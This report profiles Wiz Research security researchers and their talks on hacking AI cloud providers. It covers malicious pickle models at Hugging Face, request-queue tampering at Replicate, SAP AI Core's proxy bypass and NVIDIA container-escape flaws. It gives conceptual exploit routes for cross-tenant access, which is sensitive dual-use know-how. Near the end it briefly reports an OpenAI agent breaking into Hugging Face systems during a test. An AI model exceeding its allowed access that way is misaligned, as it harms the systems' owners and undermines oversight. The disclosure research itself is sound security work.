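# Wiz Research's core researchers and their conference talks on hacking AI infrastructure

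## The six researchers and where they have spoken

Wiz Research is the research group of Wiz, which sells cloud security software and is owned by Google (Calcalist, *Wiz’s AI hacker hunter*, July 2026). Its researchers look for security flaws in cloud services and their underlying software, and since about 2023 some of them have concentrated on companies that store and run AI models. Shir Tamari, Nir Ohfeld, Sagi Tzadik, Hillai Ben-Sasson, Ronen Shustin and Gal Nagli have done much of that work.

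They are six of the 45 members Wiz lists for the group. About half of the 45 work in threat research, which tracks real attackers and their campaigns. Only seven work in vulnerability research, the search for flaws that nobody has reported yet. Five of those seven are Tamari, Ohfeld, Tzadik, Ben-Sasson and Shustin. The other two, Andres Riancho and Yuval Avrahami, have also spoken for the group. Nagli, the sixth researcher, works on threat exposure. In *New Class of DNS Vulnerabilities Affecting Many DNSaaS Platforms* (2021), Tamari and Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz and its chief technology officer, introduced the team's members as veterans of Microsoft's Cloud Security Group.

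The researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately and publish it once the vendor has had time to fix it. A software flaw often gets a CVE, a public identifier for a specific vulnerability. For example, in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) listed CVE-2024-0132 for the NVIDIA flaw they presented and the software version that fixed it.

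### ChaosDB and the method behind the AI work

The Wiz researchers typically start as ordinary customers of a cloud service, run whatever it allows a customer to run, and see how far they can get from there. They worked this way before they became interested in AI. A cloud service usually puts many customers, called tenants, on the same machines. Tenant isolation is the set of barriers that stop one tenant from reaching another's data or programs, and cross-tenant access means getting past those barriers to read or change another tenant's data.

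ChaosDB, from August 2021, is the clearest early case. It was a flaw in Cosmos DB, the main database service of Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, any Azure user could gain full administrative access to other customers' databases and read, change or delete their data, without already having access to the victim's systems. Wiz's *Case Study* describes how the researchers used the notebook built into their own Cosmos DB account, a tool for running small programs next to the data, to gain far wider privileges than a customer should have.

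From there they could reach, among other things, primary keys, the master passwords of individual database accounts. Cosmos DB switched the notebook feature off if a customer had not used it within three days, but Ohfeld and Tzadik pointed out in *ChaosDB* that an attacker who took the key within that window could keep access afterwards, so they told customers to replace their keys. Paganini (2021) reported in *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers* that Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August. Wiz's count of thousands of affected organisations refers to customers exposed to the flaw, not customers whose data was taken.

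For the later AI research, the most important fact about ChaosDB is that the provider was at fault, not the customers. Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* says that "everyone was vulnerable by default." A company could have set up its database perfectly and still have been exposed, because only the provider controls the isolation that failed.

Similar findings from those years include four critical flaws, which Wiz named OMIGOD, in a little-known program that Azure installs on many of its customers' Linux machines. NotLegit exposed hundreds of source code repositories through an Azure web hosting service, and ExtraReplica allowed access across accounts in Azure's version of the PostgreSQL database. The team later found related PostgreSQL flaws at Google and elsewhere. Tzadik and Ohfeld (2022) drew on this work in their talk *Cloudy With a Chance of Vulnerabilities*, which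 explained their method, from choosing a target to running their own code on a provider's managed service. They argued that cloud providers keep adding functions, and that each one gives an attacker something more to try.

This method suits AI companies rather well. An AI-as-a-service provider stores, trains or runs customers' AI models on its own machines. Much of its business is inference, running a trained model on an input to get an output. This requires loading files uploaded by strangers, and many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. A customer who uploads a model can therefore be in much the same position as a Cosmos DB customer with a notebook.

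Providers commonly use containers to keep customers' workloads apart. A container is a packaged program that the host machine separates from other programs but that still shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Breaking out of a container into its host is called a container escape. The host machines often form a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that one system manages. Each machine is a node, and a pod is one or more containers that run as a unit on a node. An attacker who has escaped from a pod to its node may be able to reach other systems on the same network, which is called lateral movement. The damage from an escape depends heavily on whether the attacker can reach those other systems.

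### The researchers

**Shir Tamari** was Head of Research at Wiz in 2021, according to the speaker biography for *A new class of DNS vulnerabilities affecting many DNS-as-Service platforms* (Luttwak and Tamari, 2021). That title may be out of date, since Wiz now lists him under vulnerability research without a rank, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Ami Luttwak* lists Luttwak as head of Wiz Research. Tamari's stated interests include the Linux kernel, Android, web hacking and blockchain. The posts on Wiz's *Shir Tamari* author page include NotLegit, ExtraReplica and a follow-up to OMIGOD about the software that cloud providers install on customers' machines with little notice.

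**Nir Ohfeld** was Head of Vulnerability Research when he spoke at SecTor, a Canadian security conference, in 2025. He specialises in web applications and in flaws in large, complex systems. His posts for Wiz run from ChaosDB to Atlas, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. Between those, he wrote about flaws in NVIDIA's AI software and a misconfiguration at Amazon Web Services that would have let an attacker take over important code repositories, including the one for a library used by Amazon's own cloud console.

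**Sagi Tzadik** is a security researcher who worked with Ohfeld on ChaosDB. Wiz's *Sagi Tzadik* author page lists his specialties as web application flaws, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code) and binary exploitation (abusing errors in compiled programs). Black Hat's *Sagi Tzadik* (2024) adds network protocols to the list and mentions his place on Microsoft's leaderboard of outside researchers who report flaws to it. He and Ben-Sasson presented the group's first large piece of AI research, on malicious models at Hugging Face, Replicate and other providers, in *Isolation or Hallucination?* (2024). They returned to that research the next spring in *The Problem with AI Cloud* (2025).

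**Hillai Ben-Sasson**, a senior security researcher, is the group member conference audiences are most likely to have seen. His specialties are close to Ohfeld's, and he has also been on Microsoft's leaderboard. He took part in all the group's AI infrastructure talks listed in the table, including three about a single NVIDIA container flaw. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson, 2025) was the first of those three. He presented it with Riancho, who had founded a security consultancy and worked as a director at the security company Rapid7 before joining Wiz.

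**Ronen Shustin** works in vulnerability research and has a much shorter public biography than the others. He is named on Wiz's technical account of CVE-2024-0132, and the description of the recorded Black Hat talk on the same flaw credits Riancho, Ben-Sasson and Shustin (2026).

Before joining Wiz, **Gal Nagli** made his name in bug bounties, the schemes under which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. He told Calcalist that he had earned more than $1 million from them. According to Bugcrowd, which runs such schemes, he worked at the start-up Enso Security and at Salesforce, then started his own company, Shockwave, which grew out of the automated tools he had written for bug hunting. Calcalist gave his title as Head of Offensive Security in July 2026, while Wiz (2026), in its programme for Black Hat a few weeks later, listed him as Head of Threat Exposure. The second title is probably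 more reliable because it comes from his employer. Under either title, his job is to find what a company has left open to the internet before an attacker does. He leads the work on Red Agent, an AI system that attacks customers' environments with their consent and reports what it can exploit.

### The talks

Most of the talks took place at four conferences. Black Hat USA is a large professional event held in Las Vegas each August, and RSAC, formerly the RSA Conference, is a similar event held in San Francisco each spring. The smaller fwd:cloudsec covers only cloud security, and SecTor takes place in Toronto. The two most recent talks on AI infrastructure were *AI Security in the Wild*, by Segev and Ben-Sasson, and *Push-Pull-Pwn*, by Ben-Sasson (2026), for which Ohfeld is also listed as a speaker.

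At SecTor, Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld gave the NVIDIA talk as *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), almost the same title as at fwd:cloudsec. Ben-Sasson and Riancho gave the Black Hat version, *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025).

| Date | Venue | Title | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2024 | Black Hat USA | Isolation or Hallucination? Hacking AI Infrastructure Providers for Fun and Weights | Ben-Sasson and Tzadik |
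| April 29, 2025 | RSAC | The Problem with AI Cloud: Hacking AI Infrastructure with Malicious Models | Ben-Sasson and Tzadik |
| July 1, 2025 | fwd:cloudsec | The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: Hacking 3 CSPs with 1 Vulnerability | Ben-Sasson and Riancho |
| August 6, 2025 | Black Hat USA | Breaking Out of The AI Cage: Pwning AI Providers with NVIDIA Vulnerabilities | Ben-Sasson and Riancho; also Shustin, by the video description |
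| 2025 | SecTor | The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: Hacking 3 Cloud Providers with 1 Vulnerability | Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld |
| March 25, 2026 | RSAC | AI Security in the Wild: Lessons from 2 Years of Hacking AI Infrastructure | Segev and Ben-Sasson |
| June 1, 2026 | fwd:cloudsec | Push-Pull-Pwn: Hacking the Cloud through Container Registry Poisoning | Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld |
| August 5, 2026 | Black Hat USA (workshop) | When AI Makes Everyone a Hacker, Context is the Secret Weapon | Nagli and Mika Maymon |
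| August 6, 2026 | Black Hat USA | One Key to Rule Them All: Taking Over a Flagship Cloud Service | Avrahami and Lior Maman |

The nine entries cover fewer than nine research projects. The first two talks share one project, and the next three share another. Of those three, the Black Hat talk covered Replicate and DigitalOcean, and the other two also covered Azure. Dan Segev, Wiz's field technology chief for data and AI, joined Ben-Sasson at RSAC in 2026 for a talk that looked back over two years of work.

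*Push-Pull-Pwn* covered a different technique, attacking container registries, the stores from which machines download the packaged programs they run. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld's abstract describes cases in which the team started with no privileges and gained the ability to replace programs in a provider's central registry with its own code. Customer systems, production systems and developers' computers may all download from that registry, so a malicious package can let an attacker move between environments that have no other connection. The cases included Hugging Face and SAP, but also Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud and Azure, and the weakness is not specific to AI.

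Nagli's session at Black Hat 2026 was partly a product demonstration. It was a workshop run by Wiz in which participants set their own AI tools against Red Agent on the same attack scenarios. Avrahami and Maman spoke at Black Hat that year about a managed database. They reported a route from a restricted customer environment to administrative access over every customer's database on the platform, which closely resembles ChaosDB from five years earlier.

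Bylines are a better guide than conference programmes to who found what, though they too can leave out colleagues who did part of the work. Shustin has a byline on the technical post about CVE-2024-0132, but the Black Hat slides name only Ben-Sasson and Riancho, and Ohfeld presented the same flaw in Toronto. Tamari, who is credited on several of the early cloud findings, is not a speaker at any of the nine sessions.

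### DEF CON

DEF CON, an older and less formal hacker convention, follows Black Hat in Las Vegas in the same week, and people easily mix up the two. Only one DEF CON talk by any of the six has a firm date and title. Luttwak and Tamari gave it on August 7, 2021, and it was about cloud services that run DNS for other companies, not about AI. DNS is the system that translates names, such as those of websites, into network addresses. In a few hours of listening, the two received internal network details from about a million Windows computers at some 15,000 companies, without breaking into any of them. They had given a longer version at Black Hat three days earlier, as *A New Class of DNS Vulnerabilities Affecting Many DNS-as-Service Platforms* (2021) shows.

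Nagli has also spoken there, according to *‘Collaboration helped me become successful’* (2024) by YesWeHack, but the bug bounty company gave neither a title nor a year, so it is unclear whether Nagli discussed AI. Two other Wiz researchers, Aminov and Shriki, presented *Auths Gone Wild*, about cloud data that its owners wrongly believe to be private, at DEF CON 33's Cloud Village.

The malicious-model research was presented at Black Hat. *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*, by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, lists no Wiz speaker among that year's official AI talks or those at the AI Village. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik appear in another tl;dr sec summary, but it covers Black Hat and a third conference as well as DEF CON, so their inclusion isn't evidence that they spoke at DEF CON.

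## Models as code: the 2024 Black Hat talk

Before they gave *Isolation or Hallucination?* at Black Hat in 2024, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik had spent about a year testing AI-as-a-service providers. They asked how susceptible these services are to attacks that expose customer data. They answered with three cases, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and the same argument runs through all of them:

1. A customer's model can carry code, which runs when the provider loads or starts the model.
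2. Providers run many customers' models on shared machines.
3. The barriers between those customers are weak.
4. So one customer can reach the models and data of others.

Wiz wrote that "AI models in practice are actually code." Pickle files are the simplest example. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that Python's pickle module stores an object as a small program for rebuilding it, and runs that program when someone loads the file. Whoever makes the file can add other instructions. The risk was already known in 2024, and Python's documentation warns about it.

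Providers share machines between customers mostly because of cost. Large models need expensive graphics processors, and few customers can buy thousands of their own, as Laliberte and Nachreiner (2024) remarked in *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap*, a podcast they recorded on the day of the talk.

The claim about weak barriers needs the most evidence, because running customers' code on shared machines is what these companies sell, and it does no harm if the isolation holds. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Wiz's Ami Luttwak argued that the isolation often fails. He said containers are easy to misconfigure and "not a secure enough barrier between tenants."

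In the abstract for the RSAC version, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik named only Hugging Face and Replicate. The Black Hat version also covered SAP.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where people publish and download AI models. It also runs many of those models itself, so visitors can try them without installing anything. Wiz published its findings about Hugging Face on April 4, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*.

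The researchers got in with a pickle file. They copied GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, changed it to run their own code on loading, and uploaded it as a private model. Then they asked Hugging Face's site to run it. Hugging Face scans pickle files and marks the ones it considers dangerous, but Wiz found that users could still run them. The altered model answered ordinary questions normally, but if the researchers typed a particular keyword, it ran a command on the underlying machine.

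At this point they controlled one container in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster hosted by Amazon. Programs inside the pod could query the cloud's metadata service, which gives a machine information about itself and temporary credentials. Only the node should have been able to use the service to prove its identity, but the researchers could use it to act as the node, which has wider privileges than a pod. They listed the other pods in the cluster and obtained secrets (stored passwords and keys) that made lateral movement possible. Wiz described the weakness as a fairly common misconfiguration, or an insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service. The team had built the same trick into a public hacking exercise before it looked at Hugging Face.

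They found a different route through Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications. A customer supplies a recipe, and Hugging Face builds and runs the application. The finished application ran in a restrictive environment where the researchers found little to use. The build step ran elsewhere, and from there they could reach an internal container registry that held other customers' packaged applications as well as their own. They could download or overwrite everything in it. An attacker could have used that access for a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. This route did not require a pickle file or any other kind of model.

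Wiz recommended that providers stop pods from reaching the metadata service and require a login even on internal registries. Hugging Face wrote that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It also said it had to divide up and strengthen the areas where models run, but didn't describe the changes in detail.

### Replicate

Replicate runs AI models for customers who send it requests over the internet. Customers upload a container that holds the model and all the software it needs. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the team built a malicious container, uploaded it and had Replicate run it. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024 and published it that May, shortly after the Hugging Face findings, according to The Hacker News (2024).

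Replicate's container was better isolated than the one at Hugging Face. It had no special privileges on its node and no account for accessing the cluster's control system. However, containers in the same pod normally share a network connection, and the researchers noticed traffic belonging to another container. That container had an open, unencrypted connection to a Redis server, a fast data store that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests.

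The researchers didn't have the password the server required, but the neighbouring container had already logged in. Their own container had enough control over the shared network to insert messages into the neighbour's connection, and the server accepted them as genuine.

The queue served many customers. An entry could include the customer's prompt, the model it was for, some details about the user and an address to notify when the result was ready. To prove cross-tenant access, the team planned to test with a request from a second account of its own. The researchers changed the notification address on a queued request so that the input and output went to a server they controlled, and showed that they could alter the output before passing it on. An attacker could have read other people's prompts and falsified the answers they received.

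*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, gives Replicate's account. The company had a full mitigation in place within 24 hours. It encrypted all its internal traffic and removed the network privileges that had let a model's container interfere with a neighbouring one, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Those changes closed this route, but Wiz got into Replicate again in 2025 through the NVIDIA flaw.

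### SAP AI Core

SAP sells business software to large companies, and AI Core is its service for training and running AI models. Customers often connect it to their other systems, so it holds keys to their accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and elsewhere. Those keys made it a valuable target, even though the service is not very well known.

The team didn't need to exploit a flaw to run code there. Wiz's *SAPwned* explains that a customer with basic permissions can submit a training job, which is itself a program. To limit what these jobs could do, SAP blocked the dangerous settings the researchers tried first, such as running as the administrator, and routed the job's network traffic through a proxy that kept it off the internal network.

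Two permitted settings let the researchers get around this restriction. One let the job look inside the proxy's container, where they found a token for reading the network's configuration. The other let them run the job under the proxy's user identity. The traffic rules had to exempt the proxy, so they no longer applied to the job.

SAP had treated the network behind the proxy as trusted. A logging service exposed its own Amazon keys, which gave access to a large store of logs. Six file stores, which held code and training data in folders sorted by customer, required no password. The most serious find was an old installation service, also without a password. Reading from it gave the researchers credentials for SAP's internal stores of packaged software, and writing to it let them install their own program with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

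An attacker with those rights could have read customers' models and data, interfered with their results, and taken the keys to their accounts on other clouds. Wiz concluded that if the internal services had required a login, bypassing the proxy would have been a minor security incident rather than a complete takeover. This seems right, because the proxy was a decent barrier but there were no others behind it.

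The repair took nearly four months:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 25 | Wiz reports its findings to SAP |
| January 27 | SAP replies and opens a case |
| February 16 | SAP fixes the first flaw and replaces the exposed secrets |
| February 28 | Wiz gets around the fix with two new flaws and reports them |
| May 15 | SAP has fixed everything reported |
| July 17 | Wiz publishes |

### Safer formats and the limits of the argument

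The obvious solution to the pickle problem is to use another format, and Hugging Face had already developed one, Safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without a program for rebuilding them. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited it. Hugging Face said it had considered banning pickle or leaving it alone, but chose a "middle ground" because so many people still used the format, often for low-risk experiments. It would scan the files, label the dangerous ones and steer users towards Safetensors. It did not rule out dropping pickle later, and complained that large technology and security firms had left it to deal with the problem largely by itself.

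HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) described a weakness in the bot that converted people's models to Safetensors, a safer format. Scanning has since improved. In October 2025, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, announced that it was connecting its analysis to Hugging Face's hub (VirusTotal, 2025).

But Safetensors would have blocked only one of the four routes described above, the altered GPT-2. Spaces accepts a build recipe, Replicate accepts a container and SAP accepts a training job, and all three run the customer's code by design. "Models are code" is therefore about right as a description of these services, though it is too strong for files, since a model in Safetensors format is just data. No scanner or file format can fix a service whose purpose is to run other people's programs, so the remaining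 defense is isolation. Shir Tamari drew the same lesson in CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, telling providers that "isolation is the key."

The evidence for weak barriers is good, but it doesn't quite support Luttwak's verdict on containers. Wiz wrote that it had used container escape techniques at Hugging Face, and TechTarget repeated this for the talk as a whole, but none of the steps Wiz published involved breaking through the kernel that containers share. The researchers used a node's identity and a neighbour's network connection, and found internal services with no password. They were exploiting mistakes in how the providers set things up around the container. This shows that containers are easy to get wrong, which was the other half of Luttwak's point. The 2024 cases provide little evidence about whether a correctly configured container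 can hold a determined attacker.

For the same reason, some commentators doubted that the findings were about AI at all. Laliberte, who had watched the talk, thought its main lesson was about basic Kubernetes security for anyone who runs untrusted programs. His co-host, who had not seen it, agreed that "these aren't AI vulnerabilities", but argued that the rush to sell AI services was leading companies to neglect the infrastructure behind them. Hugging Face said that many of the defences against these attacks are old and well known, and Wiz's Luttwak had said much the same to TechTarget. The change AI brought was that more young companies were running strangers' code on shared machines.

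It is harder to say how common the problem was in 2024, because Wiz reported three successes but not how many providers it had tested without getting in. Unit 42 found that deploying a poisoned model in Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, let an attacker steal all the other fine-tuned models (models adapted to a particular use). This outside finding confirms that an attacker can get in through a model. It is weaker evidence for cross-tenant access, because Unit 42's summary doesn't mention other customers.

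### How much customer data the team saw

Ben-Sasson told TechTarget that "we accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code." Wiz's written accounts are worded more carefully. Wiz wrote that the team "could gain" cross-tenant access at Hugging Face, and its public incident database similarly describes what a malicious model could have done. In its post on Replicate, Wiz wrote that the flaws "could have" leaked millions of models and apps. For both Replicate and SAP, it stated that "no customer data was compromised."

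The SAP case comes closest to Ben-Sasson's version. The researchers listed the contents of other customers' file stores, so they saw at least the folder and file names, and Wiz wrote of "gaining access to customers' private files." For cloud keys, Wiz used the secrets in the team's own account as its worked example.

The two versions are compatible if "accessed" means that the team was able to open the files and "compromised" means that someone took or misused them, which is probably what was meant. Nothing in the posts suggests that the researchers opened or copied millions of private models, which would have been reckless. The talk is therefore strong evidence of what an attacker could have reached in early 2024, and the number is best read as a rough estimate of how much the services held.

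In its post, Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" but didn't say whether the researchers had reached other customers' data. It also announced that it had adopted Wiz's product for finding vulnerabilities and checking its cloud settings, and it praised the product at some length. Hugging Face was therefore a Wiz customer when it praised the research. That doesn't make either company's account false, and the technical detail in Wiz's post is specific enough to stand without an endorsement.

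### Later attacks on AI platforms

About two months after Wiz's post, Hugging Face said it suspected that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of the secrets that customers stored in Spaces. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company revoked some access tokens, informed the police and data protection authorities, and didn't say how many people the breach might have affected. Neither TechRadar nor TechTarget reported a link to the flaws Wiz had found.

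In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems during a security test, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists some internal datasets and credentials among what the agent reached, but reports no sign of tampering with public models.

A wave of break-ins at AI developer platforms followed in October 2026. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine companies that had disclosed incidents by October 30, and added three more in updates over the next few days. The attackers were mainly after stored keys that give access to paid AI models. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind the attacks, and the causes that companies named were usually not isolation failures. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI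 blamed stolen credentials, Warp suspected an outside supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Fireworks then suffered a second breach through a cloud company that hosted its development machines.

Railway, which hosts software for developers, is the exception. On November 10 Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) published the company's *Incident Report*, which traces the attack to failed isolation. Railway had been building different customers' software on the same virtual machines. On October 20 an attacker used a previously unknown flaw to get partly out of one build and read files on the host machine, including a credential that the build servers used. Railway had meant the credential only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it,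 which let the attacker read records of other customers' builds, some of which contained passwords and keys. An alert reached Railway's engineers six and a half hours after the first break-in, and they needed most of another day to remove the attacker permanently.

By then the attacker had obtained and decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000. Unauthorised AI use with the stolen keys cost roughly $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. The breach closely resembles the Spaces finding, since in both cases the way in was a shared build system whose own machines were trusted too much. Railway's attacker needed only an ordinary software build, not a malicious model.

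## Containers as a barrier between customers: the 2025 NVIDIA talks

In 2025 the researchers presented a way to escape a container, after mostly finding ways around containers in 2024. The escape exploited a flaw in NVIDIA software and worked against a default installation, so it did not require a mistake by the provider. They gave the talk at fwd:cloudsec, Black Hat and SecTor, and used the flaw to compare what happened at different cloud companies after the container failed.

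The project grew out of the team's earlier work on AI-as-a-service providers. In September 2024 Wiz wrote that these companies tended to run different customers' containers on the same graphics processor (GPU). The team wondered whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's models, prompts or data to another, so it began studying NVIDIA's drivers and tools. It then noticed how much one of those tools did on behalf of containers, and set the GPU question aside to study that tool.

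### What the toolkit does

The tool was the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. A GPU's driver sits on the host machine, so a program inside a container can't normally use the GPU without help. According to Wiz, the toolkit adds a setup step just before the customer's program starts that makes the GPU and the necessary driver files available inside the container.

The setup step runs on the host, but it works on files from the customer's container image, the package from which a container starts. Most of the restrictions on the container are not yet in force, so a mistake in this step can give a customer access to the host.

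The toolkit is also very widely used. NVIDIA supports it as the standard way to use GPUs from containers, many AI platforms come with it preinstalled, and a companion product, the GPU Operator, installs it automatically across Kubernetes clusters. In their Black Hat slides, Ben-Sasson and Riancho called GPUs "the one common factor between all AI providers", so a single flaw in this layer could affect many of them. Wiz estimated that over 35% of cloud environments were affected. The danger in each environment depends on whether outsiders can supply the containers, as they can at an AI-as-a-service provider.

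### A check made too early

The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was in a feature meant to keep different software versions compatible. The toolkit took certain library files from one folder in the container and mounted them elsewhere in it. Mounting, in Linux, makes a file or folder appear in a second location without copying it. Because the customer controls the container's files, the toolkit had to make sure that none of the file paths led outside the container.

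The toolkit checked all the paths once, at the start, and then attached them one after another. A customer could arrange the files so that attaching the first one changed where a later path led. The later path was harmless when the toolkit checked it but led to the top of the host's file system by the time the toolkit used it, so the host's files appeared inside the container.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose a hotel clerk confirms at the desk that rooms 12 and 13 belong to a guest, then goes upstairs to unlock both. While the clerk unlocks room 12, the guest moves the number 13 to a stranger's door. The clerk then unlocks that door too, because he checked only the number at the desk.

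The attached files were read-only, but even read access was serious because a host's files often include passwords and keys. A read-only folder also doesn't block sockets, the channels that programs on the same machine use to communicate. The researchers could use a socket to make the host's container software start a new container with full privileges, and so take over the whole machine.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix, version 1.16.2, on September 26. Most accounts, including The Stack's *Critical NVIDIA container bug is an ‘old school’ risk to AI workloads*, rate its severity 9.0 out of 10 (critical). INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 8.3 (high). Installations that used the Container Device Interface, a different method of giving containers access to hardware,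 were not vulnerable.

### One flaw at three providers

At each provider, the researchers started with an ordinary customer workload that contained their exploit. In the fwd:cloudsec abstract, Ben-Sasson and Riancho summed up the results as one minor impact, one case of lateral movement that alerted the defenders, and one complete takeover of a service.

The takeover was at Paperspace, a GPU computing service owned by DigitalOcean. After escaping to the node, the researchers searched its files and found credentials for the Kubernetes cluster, which the slides describe as strong. When they listed the cluster's nodes, they got 727 lines, roughly one per machine. They could also read secrets stored in the cluster, such as a login for a container registry, and the slides list customers' secrets, source code and models as accessible. The pod in the slides' example ran a test container under Riancho's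 user name, which suggests the team demonstrated the access on its own material.

The researchers had reached Replicate's shared Redis queue in 2024, so they already knew what to look for. The network defences Replicate added afterwards did little to stop someone who controlled the node. The researchers found the queue's password in the information Linux keeps about running programs, and could use the central database again. An attacker with that access could have read and interfered with prompts and results for both public and private models.

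This time Replicate's staff seem to have noticed. The official abstract doesn't name the company whose defenders reacted, but an automated summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's fwd:cloudsec talk identifies it as Replicate and describes the data exposure there as limited. The Black Hat slides have only the words "plot twist" at that point, which is consistent with the summary.

The Azure result is the least documented of the three because the Black Hat talk did not cover it. According to the same automated summary, the team tested Azure Container Instances, which runs customers' containers on Microsoft-managed machines, and got no cross-tenant access.

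Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape*, an account of a 2021 attack on the same Azure service, offers a likely reason. Microsoft then ran each customer's container on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel. Someone who escaped from the container would therefore reach a machine that held no other customer's data.

That design had not been enough to separate customers in 2021. Unit 42 escaped from its container using an old, publicly known flaw and found no other customers on its node. It then noticed that a management service sent a token, or digital pass, with its commands to the node. The token worked across the whole cluster, so Unit 42 could use it to take control of all the customer pods there, around 100 in total. Microsoft stopped sending the token and fixed a second route that Unit 42 found afterwards. Microsoft was also moving the container service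 to a different kind of cluster, so the arrangement that held in 2025 may differ slightly from the one Unit 42 described.

At SecTor, Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld argued that the outcomes differed because of the services' architecture and security practices, not the flaw. This is persuasive, since the same barrier failed in each case but an attacker could reach different things from each node. Paperspace's node held credentials that worked across the cluster. Replicate's held the password to a queue that served many customers, though the company was apparently watching for intruders. Azure's probably held only the attacker's own container and no credentials that gave further access.

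The comparison still covers only three cases, which the speakers chose, and the title *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* suggests they chose them for contrast. The three services also differ in size, age and purpose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one design choice. Nearly everything known about the attacks comes from the researchers who carried them out. They reported working with Replicate and DigitalOcean on the fixes, but the talks' abstracts and slides include no account from either company. For Azure, "no cross-tenant access" means that a few skilled people didn't find a route in the time they spent, whereas Unit 42 eventually found one in 2021.

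The number of providers tested is uncertain too. In the Black Hat abstract, Ben-Sasson and Riancho claimed they had tested "all major AI platforms" and found every one susceptible. The automated summary puts the number of compromised providers at more than 10, while Wiz's technical post refers only to "multiple" vulnerable providers. These claims are compatible if the team counted a dozen or so companies as major, but the abstracts and slides name just three. "Susceptible" also seems to mean only that the escape worked, because the researchers claimed cross-tenant access "in some cases". The safest reading is that the escape worked at many providers and that there is public evidence of serious consequences at two.

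### The incomplete patch and the second escape

Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* explains that, even after NVIDIA's first fix, a specially made container could still reach the host's files through the same kind of flaw. Default installations were vulnerable up to version 1.17.3. Version 1.17.4 was vulnerable only if an administrator switched on an optional feature that lets the toolkit use compatibility libraries from the container.

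It isn't clear who noticed the gap first. Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team and says it held back the technical details for months because of this discovery. An advisory on the gap from Trend Micro's programme for reporting software flaws (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) credits Dre Cura of Trend Micro, whose report reached NVIDIA on February 11, 2025. NVIDIA's team and Cura may well have found the gap independently. Anyone who installed 1.16.2 and then stopped updating was still exposed. The Black Hat slides of August 2025 listed 1.16.2 as the fix and didn't mention the later one.

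By then Wiz had found another container escape flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which also scored 9.0. Its researchers demonstrated the escape in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and earned $30,000, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* credits the discovery to Ohfeld and Tamari.

The cause was different and simpler. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, named after the team's nickname for the flaw, explains that one of the toolkit's setup steps ran on the host with administrator rights but took some of its settings, called environment variables, from the customer's image. Environment variables can change how a program behaves when it starts, and one of them makes it load extra code. A customer could therefore make the setup step load code from their own container and run it with full control of the host. The attack needed no careful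 timing, and the instructions for building the malicious image were three lines long.

| Flaw | Made public | Cause | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Toolkit checked file paths once, before attaching any files | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The first fix was incomplete | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | A privileged setup step accepted settings from the customer's image | 1.17.8 |

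In all three cases, a trusted program on the host handled customer-controlled material before the container's restrictions were fully in place. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) recorded another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit, with a severity score of 8.5. Providers therefore need to install each update without assuming that it will be the last.

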